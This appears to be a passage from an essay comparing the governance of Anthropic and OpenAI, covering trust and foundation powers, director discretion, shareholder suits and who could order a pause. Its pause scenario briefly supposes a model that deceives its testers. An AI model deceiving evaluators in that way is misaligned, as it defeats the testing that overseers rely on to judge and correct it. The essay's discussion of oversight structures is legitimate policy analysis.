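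The trust also has less power over the board than its role in choosing a majority of directors suggests. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the trust elects three of the seven directors on its own, and the founders' votes decide another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control the committee, so the trust can be sure of choosing only three directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said trustees who disagreed with the company would have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

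Reports differ on whether the trustees can block a decision themselves. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a passage in the prospectus stating that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they can stop a decision, they presumably have to do it through the directors they choose.

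People outside the trust can overrule it. Before the offering, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic never published the size of that majority. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" (2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). A forum author who read the company's charter didn't find the provision there and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

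After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees can vote their Class E shares on certain protections in the structure, so the founders apparently need staff support to remove the trust's check on them. That could help a cautious trust if the staff are cautious too. Otherwise, the arrangement favors the same kind of alliance between chief executive and staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but with legal power as well as the threat to leave.

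### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that used to be the whole of OpenAI, holds more direct power than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every director of the company and can veto certain major transactions and changes to the company's stated purpose. It owns 26% of the stock, with a right to more if the company reaches a set valuation. Other shareholders can remove directors if the holders of two thirds of their votes agree, but they can remove only a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation can immediately appoint the replacements.

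A safety and security committee within the Foundation can veto company actions that relate to safety, including the release of a model that passes the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. The company's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

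The attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded most of these terms. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that its nonprofit would become a large shareholder without control, but it needed the two officials' approval and dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The attorneys general also required that most of the company's directors be independent of its management. SoftBank completed its investment even though the nonprofit kept control.

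OpenAI's restructuring is some of the best evidence that an ownership rule can survive pressure from investors. The investors got the limit on their returns removed, but they accepted a board they did not choose. It helped that state attorneys general had the legal power to block the restructuring. No attorney general had the same power over Anthropic's structure, because Anthropic was never a charity.

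The officials' power depends on their willingness to use it. Fried and Reiter doubt that the officials have the staff, the will or the political strength to supervise OpenAI closely. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried also says that OpenAI might ask for changes to the 2025 agreement if the structure put off buyers in a stock market listing. The officials' willingness will be tested most if OpenAI can show them how much investors would pay for weaker terms.

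### What directors may do, and who can sue

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation decide for themselves how much weight to give profit against their other duties. A balancing decision satisfies their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. A court would therefore probably accept a pause that halved the share price. It would probably also accept a decision to go ahead if the directors had read the warnings and could give a sensible reason.

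Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. In a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, and in a listed one a holding worth $2 million also qualifies. Someone who fears or suffers harm from a model cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. A shareholder who cared about safety could buy enough stock to sue, but directors without a conflict of interest would not owe damages even if they lost.

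Shareholders have a better reason to sue for too much caution than for too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies the same problem with Anthropic's trust, whose terms let the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders sue. They would be more likely to sue trustees for harming the business than for allowing something unsafe and profitable.

OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety, because a director who rejected a pause because it would hurt the share price would break its rules. But a director could reject the same pause by arguing that it would let a more dangerous rival win. The charter allows that argument because it concerns the mission, and a court would find it very hard to tell whether the director believed it.

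### A dangerous model at each lab

Suppose outside evaluators report that a new model deceives its testers. Suppose also that making it safe would take a year and that a pause would halve the share price. At Anthropic, the chief executive could order the pause. A fall from $97 to $48.50 would reduce the value of his shares by about $11.6 billion. If he kept his pledge, $9.3 billion of that would come out of his future gifts and $2.3 billion out of his own fortune.

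If the chief executive refused to pause, four of the seven directors could overrule him, so the trust's three directors would need one more vote. If the trustees wanted a pause and their directors did not, the trustees could replace those three but might not be able to replace the seventh director. A vacancy could also leave the board split three to three. The charter in force before the offering let the chief executive decide tied votes, and if that rule still applies, he could block the pause.

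If the board ordered a pause, the founders could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. An engineer with $20 million in shares could lose $10 million, so she might agree even if she took the evaluators seriously. The public shareholders could sell or complain, but they could not outvote the founders.

At OpenAI, the chief executive could also pause voluntarily. If he refused, the safety committee could block the release, and its veto might extend to further training. The company's board could order a halt too, and its directors could not lawfully cite the share price as a reason not to. If the directors did nothing, the Foundation could dismiss them all. But nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the company's board, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be judging their own decision. The attorneys general could then step in.

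OpenAI is still private, so its share price is whatever investors will pay in the next sale. The table below uses an assumed company value of $500 billion before the report.

| | Power over a pause | Loss if the share price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Can order one, or try to overrule the trust with the staff's help | About $11.6 billion each |
| Anthropic's trust | Chooses three directors and nominates another | Nothing |
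| Anthropic's employees | Can help the founders overrule the trust, or leave | Half the value of their shares |
| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | Can block a release or replace the board | About $65 billion of the Foundation's money |
| OpenAI's other shareholders | Can remove a third of the directors in a year, but not choose their successors | About $185 billion |

Anthropic's trustees have nothing to lose from a pause, but they cannot order one. The OpenAI Foundation has much more power, but a pause would shrink the fortune it hopes to spend on curing diseases and other good causes. Its directors are not allowed to consider that money when making safety decisions, but it could still influence them without their noticing.

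Someone who controls a lab but owns no shares in it has a financial cost, C, of zero in the pause condition, so she should favor any pause that lowers the total risk, even slightly. But separating control from financial interest doesn't address the replacement argument.

Nobody outside the labs has seen either structure, in its current form, stop a model against the chief executive's wishes. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release still holds after a lab misses a revenue target. This would help predict what the lab would do under greater pressure, since a lab that rushes out a model to make up for one bad quarter is unlikely to hold one back when half its value is at stake.

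### Pressure that does not need votes

Both structures block the hostile bidder in Hart and Zingales's account of amoral drift. Someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still have only 49.9% of the general votes and no say over the trust's directors. If the Class F share lapsed, the buyer could win the seats that the founders now fill, but not those the trust fills by itself. At OpenAI, the Foundation would still appoint the board even if a bidder bought out every other shareholder.

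Founder control is also common among technology companies that claim no special mission. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors evidently don't mind giving up votes when they expect high returns from the founders. Their tolerance of Anthropic's structure therefore does not show that they would accept a founder who used it to pause development.

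Staff can still press a lab to abandon a pause, because they own shares and can leave. In 2023 OpenAI's employees had no vote on who ran the company, but the board gave in to them anyway. Changing the voting rules would not remove this pressure. A lab could reduce it by paying staff more in cash instead of shares, but it would then need more money.

Suppliers can also put pressure on a lab without votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. On 20 November, Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in Class N shares, which give it almost no vote. But if Broadcom disliked a pause, it could offer worse terms on the next contract or loan. Google also bought about $10 billion of stock, and in return the financing Anthropic could later request from it fell from $20 billion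 to $10 billion.

In the short run, the offering made Anthropic more independent. The company expected to keep about $117 billion after expenses, on top of the $131 billion it already had. The total would cover about four years of costs at the third quarter's rate, even without revenue. As Zinner notes, later trades between investors do not change what Anthropic raised, so the company would keep its money even if the share price halved.

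The pressure would return when Anthropic needed more money. It would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same sum, and grant twice as many to give an employee the same pay. Its computing commitments of roughly $800 billion are more than three times the cash it now has, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) forecasts that it will burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market. The founders would keep 50.1% of the votes however many shares Anthropic sold, but it would still have to find buyers.

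### Checks that come at the wrong time

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog), Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, a legal scholar at UCLA, argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". He says legislators designed the public benefit corporation (PBC) for ordinary companies that wanted to add a public benefit, whereas OpenAI already had a mission and used the form to make profit legitimate.

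Goldblatt thinks this makes three parts of the law work badly. Rules meant to protect directors who put a mission ahead of profit now protect directors who give up some of the mission to make money. The limits on directors' personal liability cover the decisions that most need checking. And because the mission is so broad and profit is now a proper aim, nobody has a standard for judging whether directors balanced the two correctly.

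The charter's safety clause answers part of Goldblatt's argument, because directors may not trade safety for profit when they recognize a decision as a safety matter. The argument is stronger for decisions that look like ordinary business. Suppose a lab with no model awaiting release signs a ten-year contract for computers that it must pay for whether or not it uses them. The safety committee may have nothing to review, yet the contract could add billions of dollars to the cost of every later pause. By the time the committee considers a dangerous model, the company may be almost unable to afford to stop.

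Goldblatt also doubts that tighter rules would deal with government coercion or an executive who bypasses the board. He uses the February 2026 dispute over military AI as a test. Anthropic refused the government's demands, while OpenAI, which had the more elaborate legal structure, did not visibly resist them. He concludes that the leaders' convictions, rather than the legal structure, made the difference.

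Two companies are too few to establish that, and they may have disagreed about which uses of AI were acceptable. The case does show that a strong structure is not enough if the people in charge don't want to resist, but it is weaker evidence about how much a structure can help leaders who want to resist.

### Guardians who go too far

Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure, in which the people guarding a mission do too much. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following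 months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

The directors hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis, after which Altman stayed and several safety-minded researchers left to found competitors. They add that safeguards at one lab would do society little good, because rivals without them would rush to take up whatever that lab abandoned.

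Two failures are a small sample, and other events may have contributed to the fall in Unilever's shares. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes the paper discusses. But the warning applies to a lab's board that orders a pause. If the staff think the pause is senseless, the board may be unable to sustain it and may lose the lab's best safety researchers.

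A kill switch should make guardians more careful, since they know that investors can dismiss them. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use it when humanity was really in danger. But people would disagree about the danger. If the evaluators put the chance of a disaster at 2%, shareholders about to lose half their money would have a strong reason to believe it was 0.2%.

### The case for discretion

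Defenders of these structures reply that a mission needs people who are free to use their judgment. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's legal designers, explains that the PBC form lets directors pursue both shareholders' returns and the mission, and that the trust builds on this freedom. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as balancing the two when the company's decisions could have consequences far beyond it. Nobody can list those occasions in advance, so a fixed rule written in 2023 might have required a pause over a harmless model and missed the dangers that appeared in 2026.

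Discretion also helps directors refuse money. In Gadinis's example, Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter's estimated worth that the directors' duty to shareholders required them to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a PBC could have turned him down. Similarly, Anthropic's directors could turn down the profits from a dangerous model without having to pretend that doing so was good for the share price.

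This is a good defence of the freedom to pause, but the same freedom lets directors choose never to pause. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really think their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about public benefit. If so, directors could use their discretion honestly and still approve every release.

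The labs could keep most of the discretion and make its use easier to judge by requiring the board to publish its reasons, and the names of those who voted, whenever it released a model against the evaluators' advice. Goldblatt thinks a structure cannot prevent failure, and that roughly the most it can do is make failure visible and damaging enough for governments to respond. The same requirement should apply when a lab signs a computing contract that would make a later pause much more expensive.
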